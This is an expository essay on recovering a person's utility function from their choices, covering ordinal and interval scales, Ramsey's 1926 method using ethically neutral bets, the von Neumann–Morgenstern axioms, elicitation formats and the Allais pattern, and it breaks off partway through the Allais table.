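# Recovering a person's utility function from their choices, and whether it reflects their values

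## Preferences, utility and what recovering a utility function means

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person's choices look like attempts to get the highest number or, when outcomes are uncertain, the highest number on average. Economists, decision analysts and philosophers use these functions to represent what someone wants in a form they can calculate with. Nobody can observe the numbers directly, so an analyst has to infer them. The analyst can question the person or offer them choices, which is called elicitation, or work from choices the person has already made, such as purchases.

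Anyone who recovers a utility function from a person's choices, or judges such a recovery, has to ask which utility function, if any, the choices determine, and whether that function reflects the person's considered values. Considered values are what the person endorses as worth pursuing after informed reflection, and still endorses after seeing what that implies. Mathematics goes a long way towards answering the first question but helps much less with the second, and it is easy to mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the other.

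### Preference

A preference is a comparison made from someone's point of view, such as ranking tea above coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as "subjective comparative evaluations". The basic relation is usually weak preference, where the person regards A as at least as good as B. If the person also regards B as at least as good as A, they are indifferent between the two. If not, they strictly prefer A.

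Some economists use "preference" to mean only a pattern in what a person chooses, but most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgement that helps to explain the choice. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who takes an apple over a banana because they wrongly believe the banana is made of wax. That person may well like real bananas better. Choices also hide indifference, since a person who does not care either way still has to pick something. So it is safer to treat the person's ranking of the options as the preference and the choice as evidence about it.

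The first of two standard conditions on preferences is completeness, which requires that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is easier to accept for investment portfolios than for a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences. Someone who can't rank these isn't necessarily indifferent. They may not have thought about it, and a little reflection would uncover a view they already hold. There may be nothing about them that settles the matter either way. Or they may find no common basis for comparing the two. An analyst who insists on an answer will get one in most of these cases, but the answer reflects an existing preference only if the person already held a view. Otherwise, the question has probably helped to create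 the preference.

Many theorists deny that rationality requires completeness. A popular weaker requirement is that the gaps in a person's preferences could be filled in without creating a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces this idea to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

The other condition, transitivity, requires that someone who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. The standard defence of this condition uses the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

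People's preferences can appear to run in a circle. The philosopher John Broome describes Maurice, who would choose Rome over the mountains because mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because staying home would be cowardly. Broome thinks that if the available alternatives change how a person sees an option, the description of the option should include that. Staying home after turning down the mountains is then a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome, so Maurice's choices are consistent. This seems right about Maurice, but an analyst who may split outcomes as finely as they like can make almost any set of choices look consistent.

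Indifference may not carry over along a chain of options. In a row of a thousand cups of coffee, for example, the first might have no sugar and each later cup one more grain than the cup before it. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups may be indifferent between them, yet clearly prefer the first cup to the last. This complicates measurement, because the main methods of recovering a utility function search for points of indifference.

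### Numbers that carry only an order

If a person's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, we can always number the options so that preferred options get higher numbers and equally preferred options get equal numbers. For someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 0 and −8. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, give the example of five positions on a scale of preference, which can be labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The person's behaviour gives no reason to choose one series over the other. Such numbers are called ordinal utilities because they represent only the order of the person's preferences.

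An order of preference is enough for choosing between things one is sure to get, but not for choosing between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory gives an example. One gamble gives an even chance of two outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of two outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If the top outcome is relabelled 10 instead of 5, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, so the new labels are as good as the old ones. But the averages are now 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better, even though only an arbitrary label has changed.

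### Numbers whose differences mean something

What gambles require is a scale on which the gaps between numbers carry information. Temperature is the familiar model. To turn degrees Celsius into degrees Fahrenheit, one multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32:

| Celsius | Fahrenheit |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 68 |
| 30 | 86 |

The steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are equal, and they are also equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. Ratios, however, change with the scale. 20 is twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on either scale.

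The conversion is a positive affine transformation, which replaces a number u with a·u + b, where a is greater than zero. The multiplier a changes the size of the unit, and b moves the zero point. (A negative a would reverse the order.) A positive affine transformation preserves both the order of the numbers and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Squaring positive numbers, as in Hicks and Allen's second series, preserves only the order. The positions 1, 2, 3 are evenly spaced, but their squares 1, 4, 9 are not. Utilities that are arbitrary only in their unit and zero are called cardinal or, more strictly, interval-scale. Some writers also use "cardinal" for scales with a natural zero, such as length, but the theory of choice under risk does not need one.

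An analyst who has only a person's preferences can get information about gaps from preferences between gambles, as an example in the same encyclopedia entry shows. A traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. The analyst sets Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, which is as conventional as calling the freezing point of water 0. The analyst then offers a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and varies the odds until the traveller is indifferent. Say this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4.

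To turn the answer into a number the analyst needs the notion of expected utility: the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For this lottery it is

1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The traveller finds Bangkok exactly as good as the lottery, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4, three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

The analyst can use this number to predict choices the traveller has not yet faced. A fair coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff has an expected utility of 1/2, which is less than Bangkok's 3/4, so the traveller should prefer Bangkok to the coin toss. If they do not, either the earlier answer was unreliable or the traveller does not rank gambles by expected utility.

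Had the analyst started with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, the same answer would have put Bangkok at 4, since 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 5 = 4. Each new number is four times the old one plus one. No such change of scale can alter the ranking of gambles. If an option gives outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then replacing every u by a·u + b turns the option's expected utility EU into

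p₁(a·u₁ + b) + p₂(a·u₂ + b) + … = a·EU + b,

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every option's expected utility moves by the same rule, and so the order of the options stays put. There is no further freedom: once the analyst has fixed the numbers for Amsterdam and Cardiff, the traveller's indifference fixes the number for Bangkok.

A representation theorem proves that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described by a numerical function of a stated kind. In the version for lotteries in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a utility function that ranks lotteries by expected utility just as the person does. This function is "unique up to positive affine transformation", which means that all the functions that fit the preferences in this way differ only in their unit and zero point.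 Recovering a utility function therefore means finding this family of functions and picking one for convenience.

This method seems circular, because the analyst uses expected utility to find the utilities, while one normally calculates expected utility from utilities already known. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* answers that the analyst is applying the principle backwards, and that measuring anything unobservable requires an assumption linking it to something observable. A mercury thermometer, for example, relies on mercury expanding as it warms. This is a good reply, but the measurement is still only as sound as the assumption that people rank gambles by expected utility, which may or may not be true.

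### How the idea developed

Nineteenth-century economists largely thought of utility as an amount of pleasure, and supposed that people prefer whatever gives them more. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that no one could measure such amounts, and proposed that economists use only the order of preferences. Hicks and Allen rebuilt the theory of consumer demand on that basis.

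Frank Ramsey showed in a 1926 paper that choices under uncertainty reveal more than a ranking of options. His method uses bets on matters the person does not care about. In 1938 Paul Samuelson instead tried to define preference by choice alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler method related to Ramsey's, using lotteries with known probabilities, and most later work on expected utility builds on theirs.

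In the modern theory, Cardiff has more utility because the traveller prefers it. This reverses the pleasure theory, in which the traveller prefers Cardiff because it has more utility.

### Consistent choices and considered values

Suppose a woman buys twenty cigarettes every morning, always ranks the brands in the same order, and gives up her lunchtime sandwich to pay for them whenever the price goes up. Her purchases never conflict, so an analyst could easily fit a utility function to them that ranks cigarettes above the sandwich. But when asked, she says that she has read what cigarettes do to her lungs and wishes she did not want them.

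Suppose she has a neighbour who buys the same things at the same prices. He has read the same leaflets and thought about it just as hard, but has concluded that the pleasure is worth the risk. Any method that works from purchases alone must return the same utility function for both of them. If that function reflects his considered values, it does not reflect hers. Both choose with perfect consistency, so consistency cannot explain why the function reflects one person's values and not the other's.

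People do say flattering things about themselves, so a sceptic has some reason to judge her values by her spending rather than by her stated regret. But the neighbours' purchases look alike so far only because nobody has offered them a choice on which they would probably differ. She might pay a good deal for a treatment that removed the craving, and he would pay nothing. Even a full record of choices would need interpreting, because a person can act against their own reflective judgement on treatments as well as on tobacco.

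Decision theory offers a deliberately minimal account of rationality, so none of this is a defect in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject sets aside questions about "appropriate desires" and reasonable beliefs. Philosophers who want to connect preferences with a person's good have usually added conditions. Richard Arneson, for example, appeals to the preferences a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with full information and no errors of reasoning. Those preferences are hard to work out from the ones the person has now.

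More questions would help, but there are often too many to ask. Twenty outcomes make 190 pairs, before the analyst asks about any lotteries. Every elicitation ends, and the condition under which it ends, planned or not, is its stopping rule. Questioning may end because the answers have come to agree with one another, because the person is tired, because the money has run out, or because someone has already taken the decision the answers were meant to inform. Stopping early is often sensible. A person choosing one object out of five, who knows which she likes best, has no need to rank the other four. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that people may properly stop deliberating and decide while their moral and economic conflicts remain unresolved. But stopping early can limit what an analyst may conclude. Someone who has said only that they prefer tea to coffee and coffee to milk has had no chance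 to contradict themselves, because nobody has asked them to compare tea and milk.

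## Ramsey's procedure, step by step

Ana has five job offers, in research, teaching, a museum, the civil service and sales. She likes research best and sales least, and an analyst wants to find out where the other three fall between them. The analyst could use lotteries with stated odds for the traveller choosing between Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. Frank Ramsey's method needs no stated odds, because it also measures how likely the person thinks each outcome is. In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1926) mainly wanted to measure how strongly people believe things. His approach required first measuring how much they value things, so he ended up with a method for both.

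### Belief and desire in one choice

Suppose Ana could take the teaching job for certain, but instead accepts a gamble that gives her research if it rains on 1 May and sales if it stays dry. If research has a utility of 1 and sales has a utility of 0, the gamble's expected utility equals her degree of belief in rain. Her choice therefore shows only that this degree of belief is higher than her utility for teaching. She may believe in rain to degree 0.6 and value teaching at 0.5, or believe in rain to degree 0.3 and value teaching at 0.2. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, describes the difficulty as untangling what beliefs and desires each contribute to a choice.

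The traditional way to measure a person's beliefs was to offer them bets for money and find the lowest odds they would accept. Ramsey thought this "fundamentally sound" but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, and because some people enjoy betting while others hate it. Small stakes reduce the first problem, but then people may not bother to think about the bet. Ramsey wanted to replace the money with stakes measured in the person's own values.

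For this, Ramsey had to assume that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they desire, and that when in doubt they weigh each outcome by how strongly they believe it will happen. In other words, they maximise expected utility. He knew that psychologists had abandoned this theory, and compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although it is false. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, suggests that the assumption only has to hold for preferences a person forms after conscious deliberation, when sober and not in distress. That makes it easier to believe, but it also means that much everyday behaviour is poor evidence for the method.

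### Finding an even chance

Ramsey gets past the obstacle by looking for a gamble whose condition Ana does not care about in itself and considers as likely to be true as false.

The condition in a gamble can change how much the prize is worth. A gamble might give Ana the research job if the government cuts science funding, but that job would be worse than the one she ranked at the top. Ramsey called a proposition ethically neutral if whether it is true makes no difference in itself to how the person values anything. The usual candidate is the proposition that a certain coin will land heads.

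To find out whether Ana believes in heads to degree one half, the analyst asks her to compare two gambles:

- research if heads, sales if tails
- sales if heads, research if tails

Say she is indifferent. Write b for her degree of belief in heads, and R and S for her utilities for research and sales. Then

b·R + (1 − b)·S = b·S + (1 − b)·R,

which rearranges to (2b − 1)(R − S) = 0. Ana prefers research to sales, so R − S is not zero, and b must be 1/2. The analyst has learned one of her degrees of belief without knowing any of her utilities except that two of them differ. MacBride, Marion and colleagues (2023), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, show where ethical neutrality enters the derivation. Strictly, the first gamble offers "research and heads", and only because heads is neutral can the analyst treat this as worth the same as research.

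The test depends on whether Ana believes the coin is fair, not on whether it is. If she suspects that it favours heads, she will prefer the gamble that gives her research if the coin lands heads, and the analyst must look for another coin. The test also needs two outcomes that she ranks differently, because someone indifferent between all outcomes would be indifferent between all gambles, and the analyst could learn nothing about their beliefs.

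### Equal differences and midpoints

With an even chance in hand, the analyst can compare differences in value. Take any four outcomes α, β, γ and δ, and let p be the neutral proposition. Ramsey's definition is that the difference between α and β equals the difference between γ and δ if the person is indifferent between "α if p, δ if not" and "β if p, γ if not". The reason is that indifference means

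½α + ½δ = ½β + ½γ,

so α + δ = β + γ, and therefore α − β = γ − δ.

Suppose, for example, that Ana holds the gamble "museum if heads, civil service if tails" and the analyst offers to swap it for "research if heads, sales if tails". The swap moves her up from the museum to research if the coin lands heads, and down from the civil service to sales if it lands tails. She thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so if she does not care whether she swaps, the step up must be as big as the step down.

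The simplest equal differences are the two halves of an interval. An outcome lies halfway between two others if having it for certain is as good as a coin flip between them. The analyst sets research at 1 and sales at 0 and gets three answers from Ana:

| Job for certain | As good as a coin flip between | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching | research (1) and sales (0) | 0.5 |
| Museum | research (1) and teaching (0.5) | 0.75 |
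| Civil service | teaching (0.5) and sales (0) | 0.25 |

The same method extends the scale above 1 and below 0. If an orchestra offered Ana a place, and she were indifferent between research for certain and a coin flip between the orchestra and sales, the orchestra would be at 2. If she were indifferent between sales for certain and a coin flip between research and some worse job, that job would be at −1.

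Real job offers rarely fall exactly at the halfway points. The analyst could adjust the salaries until they did, or could accept a range. If Ana preferred teaching to a coin flip between research and sales, the analyst would know only that teaching's utility was above 0.5.

### A question whose answer is already settled

Ana's answers to three questions have fixed her utility scale. The analyst can now ask her to compare a coin flip between the museum and the civil service with teaching for certain, a question whose answer the scale already implies. The flip has an expected utility of ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.5, the same as teaching, so Ana must find the two equally good.

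There are ten coin flips between two of the five jobs, and the scale fixes the value of the seven that the analyst did not use. For example, a flip between research and the civil service has to be as good as one between the museum and teaching, since both come to 0.625. If Ana's answers about these flips match the scale, the analyst has some evidence that the numbers describe a stable pattern in her preferences. Her first three answers could not have provided this evidence, because they could not have conflicted with one another.

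Suppose she says instead that she prefers teaching to the flip between the museum and the civil service. No assignment of utilities fits all four answers. As with the traveller, either one of the answers is unreliable, and she might want to revise it, or she does not rank gambles by expected utility. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) lists expected utility among the premises of Ramsey's method of measuring belief, and extends it to people whose sensitivity to risk violates this premise.

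If Ana is cautious, she might think heads and tails equally likely but give the better job in any coin flip a weight of only 0.4 and the worse one 0.6. The coin would still pass its test, and she could still give the three answers in the table, but teaching would now be at 0.4, the museum at 0.64 and the civil service at 0.16. A flip between the museum and the civil service would be worth 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.352, less than teaching's 0.4, so she would prefer teaching. In general, if the weight on the better job is w, the flip is worth 3w² − 2w³ and teaching is worth w. For w strictly between 0 and 1, these are equal only when w is one half.

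One redundant question is enough to expose a steady aversion to risk of this kind. An analyst who had stopped after three questions would have given teaching a utility of 0.5 and missed the aversion. But the extra question can't distinguish caution from a mistaken answer, because both can produce the same conflict.

### From values to degrees of belief

The analyst can now go back to the rain. Suppose Ana finds the civil service for certain exactly as good as "research if it rains on 1 May, sales if it stays dry". In general, if α for certain is as good as "β if p, γ if not", Ramsey defines the person's degree of belief in p as

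(α − γ) / (β − γ).

This is the expected utility formula solved for the degree of belief. For Ana it gives (0.25 − 0)/(1 − 0), or 0.25.

Ramsey had to assume that different stakes would give the same degree of belief. If Ana believes in rain to degree 0.25, then "museum if it rains, civil service if it stays dry" is worth 0.375 to her, and she should find it as good as a coin flip between teaching and the civil service. If different stakes give different results, Ana has no single degree of belief in rain for the method to find.

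The condition no longer has to be neutral, as long as the analyst values each outcome together with the condition that brings it about. In the science funding example, if Ana values research after a cut at 0.75, the cut doesn't change how she values sales, and she finds the civil service (valued at 0.25) as good as "research if the government cuts funding, sales if not", then her degree of belief in the cut is 0.25/0.75, or one third. An analyst who forgot that the cut makes the research job worse would use 1 instead of 0.75 and get one quarter.

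Suppes (2006) points out in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* that Ramsey starts with axioms for measuring utility, which need only one degree of belief, one half. Ramsey then defines every other degree of belief.

### What the axioms require

Ramsey listed eight axioms that are meant to guarantee that the procedure works. In plain words, and with some help from Elliott's restatement, they are roughly as follows:

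1. There is an ethically neutral proposition that the person believes to degree one half.
2. Any such proposition gives the same results as any other. Also, if the step from β to α equals the step from δ to γ, then both are steps up, or both are steps down, or both are no step at all.
3. Indifference is transitive.
4. If one difference equals a second, and the second equals a third, then the first equals the third.
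5. Given any three outcomes, there is a fourth that completes a pair of equal differences.
6. Between any two outcomes there is one exactly halfway.
7. "Any progression has a limit." Ramsey did not explain this, and Elliott's guess is that for every gamble there should be some outcome exactly as good as it.
8. No outcome is so much better or worse than the others that no number of smaller steps would reach it. Ramsey gave only the name of this one, the axiom of Archimedes.

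Some of these axioms concern Ana's consistency, and others concern how many outcomes she has to compare. Her five jobs do not satisfy the second kind. No job is halfway in value between research and the museum, and none is as far below sales as the museum is below research. The axioms require an outcome halfway between any two that differ in value, so they require infinitely many outcomes, and no analyst can ask about all of them. Elliott adds that the longer the questioning takes, the more likely the person's beliefs and desires are to change before it is over.

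Later versions of Ramsey's procedure need weaker assumptions. Suppes and the philosopher Donald Davidson developed his idea in the 1950s, both in theory and in experiments. Elliott, in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (2024), gives a version for finite sets of outcomes. Instead of Ramsey's halfway outcomes, it requires that one can always mark off a smaller difference in utility inside a larger one, starting from either end. Five evenly spaced jobs meet this requirement. Elliott also points out that when some of the stronger axioms fail, the usual result is a range instead of an exact number. If Ana prefers "research if it rains, sales if it stays dry" to teaching, but prefers the museum to that gamble, her degree of belief in rain is between 0.5 and 0.75, which would be precise enough for most practical purposes. Ramsey did not work out the mathematics in detail because he thought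 it would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

Bradley thinks the axioms are not very convincing as rules of rationality, since few people who did not already accept expected utility would accept them. He finds the fourth especially unconvincing, because its only justification seems to be that it makes differences in value meaningful. He prefers to read the axioms as conditions under which measurement is possible. On that reading, if Ana breaks one of them, this method of measurement does not apply to her, but she is not necessarily irrational. I find no better reading in the literature on Ramsey's aims, which were to measure belief rather than to lay down rules for desire.

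### Why only the unit and zero are free

As in the traveller's case, the analyst can choose only the unit and the zero point. Ramsey's method determines the rest using only coin flips.

Suppose a second analyst records Ana's preferences with a different set of numbers, v, which also has equal differences wherever Ana's coin flips show them. Let b be the number v gives sales, and b + a the number it gives research. Teaching is halfway between them, so it must be at b + a/2. The museum is halfway between teaching and research, so it must be at b + 3a/4, and the civil service must be at b + a/4. Each of these numbers is a·u + b, where u is the first analyst's number for the same option. For example, if v puts sales at 10 and research at 50, it must put the civil service at 20, teaching at 30 and the museum at 40.

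With more outcomes, the argument is the same. Repeated halving fixes a finer and finer set of points on the utility scale, and the points on either side of any other outcome narrow down its utility. The axiom of Archimedes rules out differences in utility too small for any number of halvings to detect. Degrees of belief are uniquely determined because they are ratios of utility differences, so the constant b disappears in the subtraction and the scale factor a cancels in the division.

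The general theory behind this comes from the German mathematician Otto Hölder. It covers any quantity whose differences one can compare and lay end to end, like rods used to measure a length. If the comparisons are complete and transitive, behave properly when reversed or added, and meet conditions like Ramsey's last few axioms, then numbers can represent them, uniquely up to positive affine transformation. Bradley shows that Ramsey's coin flips turn preferences into a structure of this kind. He thinks Ramsey would have known Hölder's work, but Suppes doubts it. Ramsey stated no uniqueness theorem and proved no representation theorem, but Suppes judges his axioms "essentially correct".

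Bradley's reconstruction has errors in two places. He sets the better of two outcomes at 1 and the worse at 0, but then gives the midpoint between the halfway outcome and the worse one a value of 0.75 instead of 0.25. He swaps the top and bottom again when he extends the scale beyond them. His statement of the theorem also pairs the wrong outcomes. As printed, it implies that if research exceeds sales by more than research exceeds the museum, Ana must like a flip between research and sales at least as much as a flip between research and the museum, even though she prefers the museum to sales. The theorem is right if read with his earlier definition of differences, which pairs α with δ and β with γ, as Ramsey did.

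### Do ethically neutral propositions exist?

Every step so far depends on the coin being neutral. Ramsey defined neutrality using Ludwig Wittgenstein's theory that the world is made up of atomic facts, each of which could be otherwise while all the others stayed the same. A basic proposition is neutral if any two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true are equally good. Few philosophers now accept Wittgenstein's theory, and without it "differ only in" has no clear meaning.

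Bradley's definition avoids atomic facts. A proposition P is neutral if, for every proposition Q, the person is indifferent between Q, Q with P true, and Q with P false. His example is a dust storm on Mars, which has no bearing on his earthly concerns. But Elliott shows that this definition is too strict. Let Q be "either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it does not and I get kicked in the shins". Given Q, the person cares very much how the coin lands. One can construct a Q like this for any proposition that could be true or false, so none of them meets the definition or comes close to meeting it.

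The natural fix is to require neutrality only with respect to the outcomes that the gambles use. The disjunction about the money and the shins isn't one of Ana's job offers, so it no longer counts. Elliott accepts that this blocks his counterexample, but objects that Ramsey gave no reason to think that propositions neutral even in this weaker sense exist. His objection seems right as a criticism of a general theory of belief. It matters less to someone questioning Ana, because they can ask her whether she would mind getting the research job on a day when the coin landed tails.

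This assumption is also weaker than the one made by the best-known alternative, Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, from which most later decision theory descends. Savage assumes that the value of an outcome never depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. Bradley offers the counterexample that swimming is better on a hot day. Ramsey needs this kind of independence only for a few propositions, such as that a coin will land heads.

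Elliott's 2017 theorem does without neutrality altogether. Ramsey had used the same two outcomes in both gambles of his test and swapped them round. Elliott uses different outcomes that the person values equally. Suppose Ana's sister may move to her city, which Ana would love. This is far from neutral, but salaries can make up for it. Say Ana is indifferent between badly paid research with her sister nearby and well-paid research with her sister far away, and that the same goes for sales. The analyst then asks her to compare:

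- badly paid research if her sister moves, well-paid sales if not
- badly paid sales if her sister moves, well-paid research if not

Let x be the value of either version of research, y the value of either version of sales, and z her degree of belief that her sister will move. If she is indifferent between the gambles,

xz + y(1 − z) = yz + x(1 − z),

and since x and y differ, z is one half. Elliott uses the same trick to define equal differences.

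Elliott needs a different assumption in place of Ramsey's first axiom. For any two outcomes, there must be some proposition that the person believes to degree one half, an outcome as good as the first in which it is true, and an outcome as good as the second in which it is false. Elliott supports this with the example of a coin tossed long ago that had no effect on anything. For most worlds, there should be an equally good one in which that coin landed the other way. He admits that some worlds may have no such partner, and says this would likely leave gaps in the scale. That is much less serious than a failure of Ramsey's first axiom, which would leave most of Ramsey's other axioms with nothing to refer to.

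The theorem gives a utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformation. If different stakes yield the same degree of belief, it also gives a unique set of degrees of belief. These need not obey the laws of probability, and the theorem covers only gambles with two outcomes. Elliott counts both as advantages, because ordinary people are not perfectly coherent. But the utilities an analyst recovers for Ana this way are not guaranteed to predict her choices among gambles with three or more outcomes.

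### Offering worlds, and changing beliefs by asking

Ramsey used entire possible courses of the world as outcomes, rather than jobs. He imagined an analyst with "the power of the Almighty" who offers them to the person. He wanted each outcome to leave nothing open, so that its value would not depend on any further beliefs. As Elliott says, no ordinary person can take in even one such world in all its detail. A complete world also settles how the coin lands, so the same world cannot be the prize on both heads and tails. Ramsey noticed this and let some of his outcomes leave the coin open, which is why he needed the coin to be neutral.

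In practice, an analyst has to use something coarser, such as "the museum job", and the utilities then depend partly on the person's beliefs. Ana's 0.75 for the museum reflects what she expects the job to be like. If she heard that the museum was about to lose its best curators, the number would fall, although she would still care about the same things. Elliott notes that Ramsey's axioms do not guarantee that a person's utility for a coarse outcome equals the average of her utilities for the worlds it covers, and suggests that the theory may need a further condition to ensure this.

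Offering someone a gamble may also change what it is meant to measure. Ramsey made this objection to bets, which he compared to measuring an electric field by putting a charge into it. Richard Jeffrey applied the objection to Ramsey's own method. Persuading someone that tomorrow will be sunny if a coin lands heads and snowy if it lands tails means changing their beliefs about what controls the weather, so the degrees of belief it yields may be partly a product of the measurement. Ana is in a better position than most, because she could really let a coin decide which of her five offers to accept. But an analyst could not honestly offer her a gamble on peace, or on her sister's health, to find out how she values them.

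Bradley replies that Ana doesn't have to believe in the offer. The analyst can ask which of the possibilities she would prefer to be true, and build the ranking from her answers. Ana has to judge her own preferences, but only by comparing possibilities. She doesn't have to report her degrees of belief and desire directly, which Ramsey thought people could not do reliably, because the analyst still derives the numbers using the theorem. The method also differs from merely recording what she picks, which Bradley says would be "just as applicable to earthworms as to philosophers".

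This deals with most of Jeffrey's objection, provided Ana can keep her other beliefs fixed while she imagines the gambles. But the evidence now consists of what she says she would prefer, so an analyst can no longer use it to check her words against her conduct. That may not matter if the analyst wants to know what she would endorse on reflection, since the questions at least make her reflect.

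## Asking about lotteries with known probabilities

Ramsey's method is slow because the analyst has to find a coin that Ana thinks is fair, and then outcomes that lie exactly halfway between others. If the analyst can state the odds and Ana believes them, the analyst can skip both searches and adjust the chances instead of the jobs. The traveller's question about Bangkok worked this way. A similar question with research and sales as the prizes would be enough to place the museum job at 0.75. Ramsey's method took two questions, and it needed the teaching job to lie halfway between those two prizes.

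Ramsey measured degrees of belief. An analyst who states the odds skips that step by assuming that Ana's degree of belief in getting each prize equals the stated probability. If she suspects that someone has rigged the lottery, the analyst will mistake her suspicion for evidence of how much she likes museums.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a lottery is a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. The prizes can themselves be lotteries, and the theory treats a two-stage lottery as the same thing as a one-stage lottery with the same final chances. The theory has four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are the familiar conditions on preference, applied now to lotteries. Continuity and independence are new:

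- **Continuity.** If L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- **Independence.** L is at least as good as M if and only if "L with probability p, otherwise N" is at least as good as "M with probability p, otherwise N", for any N and any p above zero.

Independence is the most disputed axiom. Suppose the traveller who prefers Bangkok to a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff now faces a 20% chance of a strike that would keep them at home whatever they booked. Independence requires them to still prefer Bangkok. If the strike happens, their booking makes no difference, and if it doesn't, they face the choice they have already made. The traveller will never get both Bangkok and the strike, so it is hard to see how one could spoil the other, as two foods on the same plate can. The usual reply is that Bangkok was attractive partly because it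 was certain, and the risk of a strike removes that certainty.

According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries as the person does. This function is unique up to positive affine transformation.

The proof is also a recipe. Set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. By continuity, every other outcome is as good as some chance of the best against the worst, and that chance is its utility. Now take a lottery that gives Ana the museum with probability 0.4 and the civil service, whose utility is 0.25, with probability 0.6. By independence, the analyst can replace each job with the lottery that Ana finds equally good, without changing the value of the whole. What remains is a chance of research of

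0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45,

with sales otherwise. The analyst can boil down every lottery over the five jobs in this way, and Ana should prefer whichever gives her the greater chance of research. That chance is the lottery's expected utility. If she violates independence, the replacement step fails, and her answer about the museum no longer tells the analyst what the museum is worth to her as a prize in other lotteries.

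### Three ways of asking

Analysts mostly use the first two of these formats. Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe proposed the other in 1996.

| Method | What the analyst looks for | Result under expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard gamble | the chance p of the best outcome, against the worst, that is as good as x for sure | u(x) = p |
| Certainty equivalent | the sure outcome x that is as good as a fixed chance p of the best, against the worst | u(x) = p |
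| Trade-off | a series of amounts x₀, x₁, x₂ separated by equal steps in utility | u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀) |

The standard gamble suits outcomes that can't be adjusted by degrees, such as jobs or states of health. It takes one question for each outcome, and the answer is that outcome's utility.

The certainty equivalent needs an outcome that comes in amounts, such as money or years of life. Its advantage is that people can answer in dollars or years, which most of them use more often than probabilities. They can also choose between options instead of naming a figure. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 graduate students to choose between a gamble and each of seven sure amounts, then used seven more closely spaced amounts to narrow down the point at which each student switched. The procedure was spread over three separate sessions, but the answers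 were still noisy. When students valued the same gamble again on another day, the two sets of values had an average correlation of only 0.55.

The trade-off method takes longer to explain. The analyst first asks what amount x₁ would make "x₁ if heads, $10 if tails" as good as "$50 if heads, $20 if tails". Say the answer is $62. The analyst then puts $62 where the $50 was and asks for x₂, and say the answer is $75. Let h be the weight the person gives to heads and t the weight they give to tails. The two answers imply

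h × [u(62) − u(50)] = t × [u(20) − u(10)]

h × [u(75) − u(62)] = t × [u(20) − u(10)].

The right-hand sides are the same, so the steps from $50 to $62 and from $62 to $75 are equal in utility, whatever h and t are. Ramsey's test compares one step directly with another, so it works only if heads and tails carry equal weight. Wakker and Deneffe compare both steps with a third, so their method would work on the cautious version of Ana, who gave the better prize in any coin flip a weight of 0.4, as long as heads always carried the better prize. The analyst would not need to know the probability of heads.

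The method can't handle five fixed job offers. Each answer also becomes part of the next question, so a mistake about x₁ carries over into x₂ and all later values. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, criticised the conventional methods for chaining answers in this way, and the criticism applies at least as strongly here.

### The Allais pattern and probability weighting

If people ranked gambles by expected utility, the choice of method would be a matter of convenience, because all three would recover the same function. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices that no utility function can fit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give Leonard Savage's version, which is easiest to follow as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

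| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
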